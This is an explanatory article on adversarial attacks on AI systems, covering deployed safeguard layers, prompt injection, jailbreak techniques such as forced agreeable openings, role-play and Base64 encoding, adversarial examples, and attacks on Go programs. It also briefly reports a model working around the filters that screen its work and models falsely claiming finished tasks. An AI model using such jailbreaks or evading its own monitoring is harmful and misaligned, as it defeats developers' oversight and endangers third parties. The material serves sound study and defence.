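# Adversarial attacks on deployed AI models

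## What an attack on a deployed model is

An adversarial attack on an AI model is an attempt to make the model behave in a way that its developer or user does not want. Researchers studied attacks on systems such as spam filters, malware detectors and image recognisers long before chatbots became popular. The classic attack on an image recogniser uses an adversarial example, which is an input altered, often very slightly, to make the model give a wrong output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, mentions stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs and autonomous cars that swerved into oncoming lanes.

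Language models have given attackers more possible goals. One attacker may want a model to write something its developer prohibits, such as help with building a weapon. Another may want a model that manages someone's email to forward the messages. In both cases the model is already deployed, meaning its training is over and people are using it. Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, happens before deployment and is a separate subject.

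An attack requires someone who is trying to make the model fail, but models also fail on ordinary requests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tracks these accidental failures and found its model Mythos 5.1 less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs (respond to material that nobody supplied) or to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such failures from their taxonomy. A developer can estimate how often accidental failures happen by sampling ordinary use, but that estimate is a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail and then sends those.

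Some failures are neither accidents nor attacks. If a person openly asks for something harmful and the model complies, the person has misused the model without having to bypass any safeguard. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who catalogued 116 attacks and 63 defences, therefore score models separately on plainly harmful requests and on attacks. They found that a model can handle the plain requests well and still fail under attack. Other failures involve no outsider. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 itself worked around the automated filters that screen its work, though very rarely.

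### The layers of a deployed system

A chatbot or AI assistant consists of several pieces of software. The central one is the model, a trained network. It is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, usually billions of them. The developer first trains the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. This gives the network many abilities that the developer wants and some that the developer does not want anyone to use, because text about chemistry, for example, includes text about poisons.

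The developer then gives the model refusal training, which teaches it to decline prohibited requests. People or other AI models rate its answers, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls this kind of training the first line of defence against misuse, but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

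Whoever builds a product on the model then writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in ordinary prose. A bank might tell the model to act as a customer assistant, keep its answers short and discuss only the bank's own accounts. The software adds this text to the start of every conversation, usually without showing it to the user. Changing a system prompt takes almost no effort, whereas changing refusal training requires another round of training.

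The network is surrounded by safety classifiers, which are separate models or small probes that flag or block harmful requests and answers. Separate classifiers are now standard for the most capable models, according to the Google researchers, but those that process text add delay and computation. A probe needs less computation because it uses numbers that the main network has already computed while processing the text.

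When a classifier flags a request, a developer can pass it to a weaker model instead of ending the conversation. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, according to the launch announcement quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. Requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was told. So did requests that looked like distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers in order to copy it. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it chose at first to block almost all biology queries, knowing that many legitimate users would be blocked too. It made finer distinctions in cybersecurity, where much of the work is dual-use. For example, a defender scanning their own code for flaws does what an intruder would do as a first step. Anthropic therefore trained the classifiers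 to distinguish four categories of request, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign.

Many systems also give the model tools, such as a browser, an email account or a program that runs code. The model itself only produces text. When that text contains a tool request in an agreed format, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A model that acts through tools this way is called an agent.

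The outermost layer is account controls. The company can check who a customer is, limit the number of queries, search past conversations for patterns of misuse and close accounts. OpenAI lists similar layers for its own models in *Path to Astra*: trained refusals, classifiers, and detection that continues after the conversation ends. All these measures are safeguards, a term for anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that no single safeguard is perfect, and it relies on the combination, an approach security engineers call defence in depth.

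Most of this stack exists only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an open-weight model. Whoever downloads it gets the network and its refusal training, but they decide whether to add any classifiers, and they don't need an account that the developer could close.

### One sequence of tokens

The text that reaches the network arrives as a single sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, which the software represents as a number. Write *s* for the system prompt, *u* for the user's message and *d* for a document that a tool has fetched. The software joins them end to end, and the network computes

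P(next token | *s* ‖ *u* ‖ *d*),

the probability of each possible next token given everything that precedes it. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

The model's input has no separate slot for instructions. Special tokens mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, and training teaches the network to give the system prompt more weight, but this learned tendency can fail. Nothing in the computation prevents a sentence in *d* from steering the output as a sentence in *s* would. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security weaknesses of language-model applications to this missing separation.

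Application builders often try to strengthen the boundary by wrapping the user's message in delimiters and adding an instruction to treat everything inside as data. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that most input-side defences work only as long as the model keeps following the added instruction while it processes the attacker's text.

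Programmers had already met this problem in databases, which take commands in a language called SQL. If a program builds its commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types, the visitor can insert a command of their own, an attack called SQL injection. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Simon Willison (2022) noticed that developers were building applications on OpenAI's GPT-3 model by the same kind of pasting, and proposed the name "prompt injection". Before that, the company Preamble had reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Ten days after that report, a Twitter user asked whether one could do "the equivalent of sql injection" to services built on GPT-3, and called it a prompt-injection attack. Willison now credits that user with the term.

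The analogy does not extend to the fix. Databases accept parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never interprets the text as a command. Willison hoped in 2022 for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he had concluded that it was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the current architecture.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

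The word "jailbreak" probably goes back to Unix systems, where an administrator can confine a program to one part of the file system, called a "jail". It became popular in 2007, when hobbyists released a tool for removing Apple's restrictions within days of the iPhone going on sale. In AI, a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and produces a prohibited output. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most prohibited requests in a domain, such as the questions about biological weapons that a developer wants its model to refuse. As with the iPhone, the person doing the jailbreaking is normally the user, working against limits that the manufacturer set.

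Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is then typically the victim.

People confuse the terms "injection" and "jailbreak" so often that Willison (2024) wrote a post to distinguish them. An attack can be both, as when a hidden instruction in a document makes a model produce prohibited text. Mia and colleagues record how an attack enters separately from what the attacker wants, and they count an injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy. If an agent has permission to send email and a planted sentence makes it send a harmless-looking message to the wrong address, they would not count this as a jailbreak, because the agent was allowed to send email.

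The attacker's aim also determines the kind of harm. Vassilev and colleagues sort these aims into four groups. Three come from ordinary computer security: making a system unavailable, making it work against its purpose, and getting at information that should stay private. They added the fourth, enabling misuse, for generative models, because the output itself can endanger third parties. A prohibited output is harmful because of its content, but a breach of confidentiality or control may involve no objectionable content. A customer list, for example, is harmful only if it reaches the wrong person, so a classifier that looks for weapons information would not stop it.

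Checking an agent's final response can also miss a breach because the damage may occur earlier. Mia and colleagues found that an agent's planning, memory and tool use could remain unsafe even when a defence had successfully filtered the final response.

### Who attacks, and with what

Asking whether a system is secure makes sense only after specifying the attacker. Security engineers do this with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and change, and what resources they have. The table gives threat models for two typical attackers, listing the goal, knowledge, access and budget of each.

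| | A user who wants a prohibited answer | A stranger who plants text for someone else's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An answer that the developer prohibits, such as code for breaking into a network | Private data from the agent's user, or an action that the user never requested |
| Knowledge | Sees every reply and refusal; can look up published attacks | Often has to guess the model, its system prompt and the user's task; may be able to practise on the same product |
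| Access | A personal account, with control of every message in the conversation | One web page, email or shared file that the agent may open; often no view of the result |
| Budget | Time and subscription fees, until the company closes the account | The cost of publishing the text, perhaps in thousands of copies |

The user and the stranger call for different safeguards. Account controls can stop the user, who has to keep coming back through an account the company can watch, but they do little against the stranger, who may never have had an account. The stranger depends on the agent happening to open the right page, and may get only one try.

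An attacker's knowledge of a model and access to it often go together, and the terms "white-box" and "black-box" cover both. White-box access includes the model's internals, including its parameters, while black-box access is limited to its inputs and outputs. Both people in the table have black-box access to their target model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

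An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Some researchers use "adaptive" more loosely. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* uses it for an attacker that revises its prompts over up to ten attempts.

How much a successful attack matters depends on uplift, which is how much more the model helps a person than other available tools would. A jailbreak that extracts a paragraph from a school chemistry book gives no uplift. The stakes rise with the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

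Cryptographers can prove that some of their schemes are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. Much of what we know about a system's resistance to attack therefore comes from red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack succeeds. The two measures can differ greatly. If red-teamers make ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and succeed exactly once on 40 of them, the attack success rate is 4% by attempt and 40% by request.

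## Adversarial examples in classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate email. It typically computes a score for each category and picks the highest. To fool it, an attacker has to change an input so that a wrong category scores highest, while keeping the input fit for its purpose. For example, altered malware still has to run, and an altered photograph should still look the same to a person.

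Early research on this kind of evasion dealt mostly with simple classifiers, such as linear ones, which multiply each input value by a fixed weight and add up the results. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used gradients to extend this work to more complicated classifiers, including neural networks. A gradient lists how much a classifier's score would change with a small increase in each input value. An attacker can compute the gradient, change the input slightly in the direction that moves the score most toward a wrong answer, and repeat until the classifier gets the input wrong.

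The researchers tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, which counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file. Removing content from a PDF can corrupt it, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. An attacker who could not see the detector's parameters did nearly as well by training a stand-in on 100 files that the real detector had labelled. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, because their scores barely changed around most malicious files, so the gradient gave no direction to follow. But the attack succeeded against them too when the researchers also pushed the files towards resembling legitimate ones.

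In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that image classifiers could fail after changes that people can hardly see. They produced such a change for every image they tried, on several networks. They also altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet, a well-known network, labelled all of them "ostrich". General sensitivity to noise can't explain these failures. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. Deliberately chosen changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

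### Why small changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that starts with the linear classifier. Write *x* for the list of inputs, *w* for the list of weights and *η* for the attacker's changes. The new score is

*w* · (*x* + *η*) = *w* · *x* + *w* · *η*,

so the attack moves the score by *w* · *η*. Suppose that no single input may change by more than *ε*. The attacker then does best by raising every input that has a positive weight by *ε* and lowering every input that has a negative weight by *ε*. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, this moves the score by *εmn*.

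If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, with weights of size 0.1, changing one input by 0.01 moves the score by 0.001. When all the changes align with the weights, they move the score in the same direction, and the total is 1.0. When their signs are random, most of them cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03. The aligned total grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but the random total grows only with its square root. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so an aligned change moves the score nearly 400 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. Testing a classifier with random noise is therefore a poor way to predict how it will respond to an attacker.

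Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build deep networks, which are nonlinear overall, from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. If so, an attacker needs to compute the gradient only once to find how to shift each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with changes that left the digits easy to read. A linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on the altered ones. One type of neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

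### Training on attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adding correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. This method, adversarial training, cut their network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, they tested the network with the same one-step attack they had used in training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues later found that when the allowed changes are large, a network can learn to handle the one-step attack and still have no resistance to one that takes many smaller steps.

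They described adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*) ~ *D*</sub> [ max<sub>*δ* ∈ *S*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an input, such as an image, and *y* is its correct label. *D* is the distribution the inputs and labels come from, and E means the average over that distribution. The network's parameters are *θ*. The attacker's change is *δ*, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than *ε*. The loss *L* increases as the network's answer gets worse.

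The attacker chooses *δ* to maximize the loss, and the developer chooses *θ* to minimize the average of these worst losses. In practice, the training program takes several gradient steps to find a harmful change to each image, adjusts the parameters so that the network does better on the altered image, and moves on to new images. If the developer could bring the average worst loss close to zero, almost no change in *S* would fool the network, but real training only approximates this.

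On MNIST, the resulting network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the test. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, the network scored 87.3% on unaltered photographs and only 45.8% under attack. The same design scored 95.2% on unaltered photographs after ordinary training, so making it more resistant lowered its normal accuracy by about eight percentage points. The method also required large networks, because small ones learned only to give the same answer every time. The protection also depends on *S*, and accuracy on the digits fell sharply when changes slightly exceeded the limit used in training.

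### Transfer between models

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, an effect known as transfer. Szegedy and colleagues observed it between networks with different designs and between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. The rates were sometimes modest. In one pair of digit networks, 6.6% of the examples made for the first fooled the second and 20.3% of those made for the second fooled the first, but larger random noise fooled neither network.

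Transfer makes black-box attacks possible. An attacker who can't compute the target's gradient can use a different model's gradient to make adversarial examples and hope that they also fool the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent inputs to a remote classifier and used the labels it returned to train a substitute on their own computer. They made adversarial examples for the substitute and submitted them to the target. Classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of them, respectively. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that 800 queries were enough for the attacks on Amazon and Google.

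These were commercial services, but the researchers attacked models they had trained on them themselves. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service trained models on customers' data, unlike Google's ready-made image recogniser. The experiment therefore showed that an attacker could fool a hosted model without seeing inside it, but not that the companies' own products would fail equally often.

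Some defences reduce transfer. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 86.0% of altered photographs when the attacker had designed the changes using a copy with ordinary training, compared with 45.8% when the attacker used the network itself.

### Rival explanations

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. The table compares the linear explanation with two later ones.

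| | Linearity | Fragile features | Too little data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Many small changes add up because the model responds almost linearly | The data contain patterns that predict the category but that a tiny change can reverse | The training set is large enough for ordinary accuracy but not for accuracy under attack |
| Why examples transfer | Models trained for the same task learn similar weights | Different models learn the same fragile patterns | One change can fool many models that have learned from too few examples |
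| What would help | Less linear models | Training that discourages reliance on these patterns | More training data |

The arithmetic of the linear explanation is exact for linear classifiers, but its extension to deep networks is doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks respond less linearly along the line between an image and its adversarial version than in a random direction, whereas the explanation requires a nearly linear response over such a short distance. The one-step attack works anyway, so a crude linear approximation seems to be good enough for an attacker even where the theory's main assumption is false.

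Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. They define a feature *f* as any number computed from the input, such as a score for how furry the animal in an image looks. With two categories, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive, because it then tends to indicate the correct category. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, including those an attacker can easily reverse.

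To test whether such fragile features really exist, the researchers took the CIFAR-10 photographs and chose a new category for each one at random. They altered each photograph slightly until an ordinary network put it in the new category, then changed its label to match. A person would think the labels were wrong, since a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". But a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, the researchers assigned all photographs from each original category to the same wrong category, so that everything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on these pictures still scored 43.7%. The tiny changes must therefore have contained real information about the categories.

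This is the most direct evidence for any of the three explanations, but it doesn't show what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these features respond to small parts of things people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as natural features, which should also help a network learn good general representations. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular set of parameters.

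*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains adversarial examples as a result of too little training data. It analyses two categories whose examples form round clouds in *d*-dimensional space, and proves that a single example can be enough to learn a classifier with an error rate of at most 1%. To keep the error rate that low under attack, the number of examples needed grows roughly as *ε*²√*d*, and no learning method can do much better.

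Real images are more complicated than round clouds, but CIFAR-10 showed a similar gap. Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network withstood attacks on almost all its training photographs, but classified only 47% of new photographs correctly under attack. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that the gap also depends on the kind of data. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that simply forcing each pixel to black or white greatly reduces the data needed. Success on digits is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs.

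### Defences that only seemed to work

Adversarial training was one of many proposed defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine others from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper had argued that its defence could withstand white-box attackers. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine relied on making the gradient unusable, and they broke six of these completely and one partly.

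A defence can spoil the gradient by rounding the input, transforming it at random or passing it through a very long chain of computations. A standard attack then gets stuck, as Biggio and colleagues' first attack did on neural networks, but the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues found them by replacing the step that broke the gradient with a smooth approximation, averaging over the random transformations, or rewriting the problem to avoid the long chain. On their own, the six defences they broke left classifiers with an accuracy of 9% or less under attack. Adversarial training did not depend on a spoiled gradient, and the network of Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 47%, close to the result they had reported.

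Athalye and colleagues argued that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence. They also listed warning signs of a spoiled gradient, such as a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one. Other researchers began to treat a defence without these signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, so their absence does not prove that a defence is sound.

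The accuracy figures from 2017 and 2018 do not describe the best current image models, but the underlying problem remains. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues still listed image classifiers among the systems that fail badly on adversarial inputs, and called good worst-case performance an unsolved problem. Work on the causes was continuing in January 2026, when *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* appeared.

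### Stickers on road signs

Most of these experiments fed altered files directly into a classifier. An attacker who alters a real road sign has less control, because a car photographs the sign from changing distances and angles, and its camera may not register very faint changes. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) therefore searched for a change that would fool a classifier across many photographs of the same stop sign. They limited the change to black and white stickers that passers-by might take for graffiti.

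The classifier labelled the stickered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every photograph from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The researchers then filmed the sign from a car driving at up to 20 mph, and the classifier gave it the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, labelled a stickered stop sign as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the stationary photographs and 87.5% of the frames from the car.

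These rates do not measure how often a self-driving car would miss a stop sign. The researchers had white-box access, attacked classifiers they had built themselves and cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it. With a partly random crop, the first classifier gave the attackers' chosen answer about 70% of the time and the second about 60%. A car must also use a separate kind of model, called a detector, to find the sign in the whole scene before classifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that the stickers did not work on detectors, but Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their method did. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposed putting a dotted sticker on the camera, so an attacker would not have to alter each sign.

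### Beating superhuman Go programs

Highly capable systems can also make such mistakes. The board game Go is a good test because the best programs are far stronger than any human and learn by playing against an opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

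The attacker was weak at Go and lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Examining more positions helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

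Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues, and KataGo's developers all tried to repair the program. Each repair worked against the attacker that had prompted it but failed against a new or retrained one. Search settings varied between tests, so the percentages below are not strictly comparable.

| Repair | Result for the old attacker | Result for a new or retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule against ending the game too early, which an earlier attacker had exploited | Won none of 1,000 games | Won 95.7% with the ring strategy |
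| Practice games that start from ring positions | Won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version | Won 47% against the May 2023 version; another attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | Won a few per cent | Won 81% |

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, but attackers beat that with ring strategies too. They suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program practises only against itself. The new attackers mostly varied details of the ring, such as its size and the stones inside it. A human who understands the trick can handle all these variations about equally well, but the repaired programs did not generalise from one to the next.

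The repairs had some value, because Wang and colleagues needed more computation for each gain in win rate against the repaired KataGo. They thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make attacks require too much computation to be practical. But the attacker that won 81% of its games against the version of KataGo that had nine rounds of this training used less than 5% of that version's training computation.

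### From classifiers to language models

Language models are also neural networks, and several of these findings apply to them. Anyone with a model's parameters can compute gradients and use them to search for harmful inputs. Attacks can transfer between models, and Wang and colleagues warned that an attacker might practise on an open system before attacking a closed one. A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one, so tests of language-model defences also need adaptive attacks.

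Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by 1% the way they can brighten a pixel by 1%. The gradient may point to a change that corresponds to no actual word, so the attacker has to look for a real substitution that moves the score in roughly the same direction. This makes the search harder but doesn't prevent it. Biggio and colleagues faced a similar problem with keyword counts, which must be whole numbers, and chose the permitted change that best matched the gradient.

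It is also unclear what counts as a small change. For images, a limit on how much each pixel may change is a usable but imperfect definition. In text, deleting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning, while rewriting every sentence can preserve it. Biggio and colleagues suggested limiting the number of words a spammer may change, so that the message still makes sense, but researchers have no agreed measure for language in general. Without one, a developer cannot easily define the set *S* that adversarial training needs.

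Many attackers of language models have no reason to keep their changes small, whereas the usual attack on an image classifier leaves a picture that looks the same to a person. Someone who wants a prohibited answer from a chatbot can write a completely new request, put it in a different context or spread it over several messages. The attack can then work because of what the text means as well as how it is spelled.

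In this respect Go is a closer comparison than image recognition, because the attacker makes ordinary legal moves and does not have to stay close to an original input. Tseng and colleagues therefore measured robustness without using distance. They asked whether an attacker could make the program commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid, how much computation it took to train a successful attacker, and whether the program could overcome the weakness by computing for longer. They chose measures that apply to AI agents in general.

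## Why safety-trained language models can be persuaded to answer

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so a jailbreak only has to present a request in a way that makes an answer more likely than a refusal. Jailbreaks still work on recent models, although Mia and colleagues note that these models resist plainly harmful requests better than earlier ones did.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses of safety training, which it called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Researchers still use this explanation in 2026. Later work added that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and that a model can learn harmful behaviour from examples in its input.

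### Competing objectives

Developers train a language model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that sets them against each other. Wei and colleagues illustrate the problem with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In simplified form, its training looked for the model π that maximises

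E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* KL(π ‖ π₀) + *γ* E[log π(*z*)].

The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) scores the model's answer *y* to a prompt *x* and comes from a separate model that imitates human ratings. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, the model before this stage of training. The last term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text *z* well. *β* and *γ* are the weights of the last two terms.

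Only the reward term in the training objective discourages harmful answers. The other terms train the model to stay close to the earlier model and to continue text in the usual way, even when that continuation is harmful. Wei and colleagues argue that more data or a larger model would not remove this conflict, because it is part of the objective.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested attacks on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. One attack told the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Models are trained to follow harmless-looking instructions like this one, and a refusal would read oddly after the phrase. GPT-4 gave a prohibited answer to 3% of the unaltered requests and 22% of those with the attack. The rate was 6% when the model was told to begin with a plain greeting instead, so the choice of phrase mattered. Another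 attack, which banned the usual wording of refusals, raised the rate to 25%, and reversing its rules brought the rate down to zero.

Role-play exploits the same conflict. The attacker asks the model to play a character without restrictions, or sets the request in a story, so that refusing would disobey the instruction to stay in character. The most successful role-play prompt in the test, taken from a website where people shared jailbreaks, worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests.

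Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt, even when the request was harmless, and Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. These refusals blocked role-play attacks, but for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks in the comparison still got a prohibited answer.

Simple role-play now works less well than some other framings, at least on small models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 50 role-play prompts to each of seven small open-weight models. Another AI model judged 14.0% of the answers at least partly harmful, compared with 53.4% when the prompt framed the request as hypothetical, fictional or educational. These rates are provisional because the researchers had not yet validated the judge against human ratings, and a preliminary check by a non-expert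 found much less harm.

### Mismatched generalisation

Before refusal training, a model learns from a much wider range of text than that training covers, so it can understand many requests that look nothing like the ones it learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this gap between a model's abilities and its safety training mismatched generalisation.

The clearest case is disguised text, where an attacker misspells words, uses a cipher or translates the request into another language. Wei and colleagues tested requests encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it could not decode Base64, so GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack.

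Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a requirement they call safety-capability parity. For example, a filter that cannot decode a message cannot detect that it is harmful, even though the model can read and answer it. This is a reason to doubt that improving a model's general ability will also make it safer.

Attackers can also exploit both weaknesses at once. A prompt that combined several simple techniques got prohibited answers from GPT-4 on 94% of the 32 requests. The same combination succeeded on 93% of 317 requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing their attacks. Companies have since replaced the models described in *Jailbroken*, but the approach remains in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at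 a time can still succeed together.

Disguised text remains a problem for small models. It was the most successful type of attack in Niloy and Rahaman's test, where the judge rated 62.3% of the answers to disguised prompts at least partly harmful. All seven models, including some on which role-play almost never worked, gave such answers to at least 56% of the disguised prompts.

Images and other media widen the gap. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies the same two causes to models that accept pictures as well as text. A developer may have trained the model to refuse a written request but not to refuse the same request in an image. Pictures also let attackers use the gradient methods that fool image classifiers, which are harder to apply to text. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that combine barely visible changes to a picture with changes to the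 text. In other attacks, the attacker develops an input on a similar model and then uses it on the target.

The evidence for both causes is indirect. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so they inferred the causes from which prompts worked. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the specific reasons for failures as poorly understood. Chen and colleagues favour a more general explanation, that jailbreaks are unavoidable because training data are always incomplete, language is ambiguous and text generation is uncertain. That may explain why every model makes mistakes, but it does not explain why an agreeable opening phrase works so much better than a greeting, a difference that the competing-objectives explanation predicts.

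### Safety training that stops after the first words

The success of agreeable openings makes more sense in light of work by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that refusal training changes mainly how an answer begins. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

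P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(*h*₂ | *x*, *h*₁) × P(*h*₃ | *x*, *h*₁, *h*₂) × …

Training can make this product almost zero by reducing only the first factor and leaving the others high. The model then looks safe in ordinary tests because it almost never starts the harmful answer. But if something makes it produce *h*₁ anyway, it will probably continue, because the later factors are still high.

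Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with versions without safety training. They gave both versions of each model harmful answers and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. The safety-trained Llama model began its response to 96.1% of harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases.

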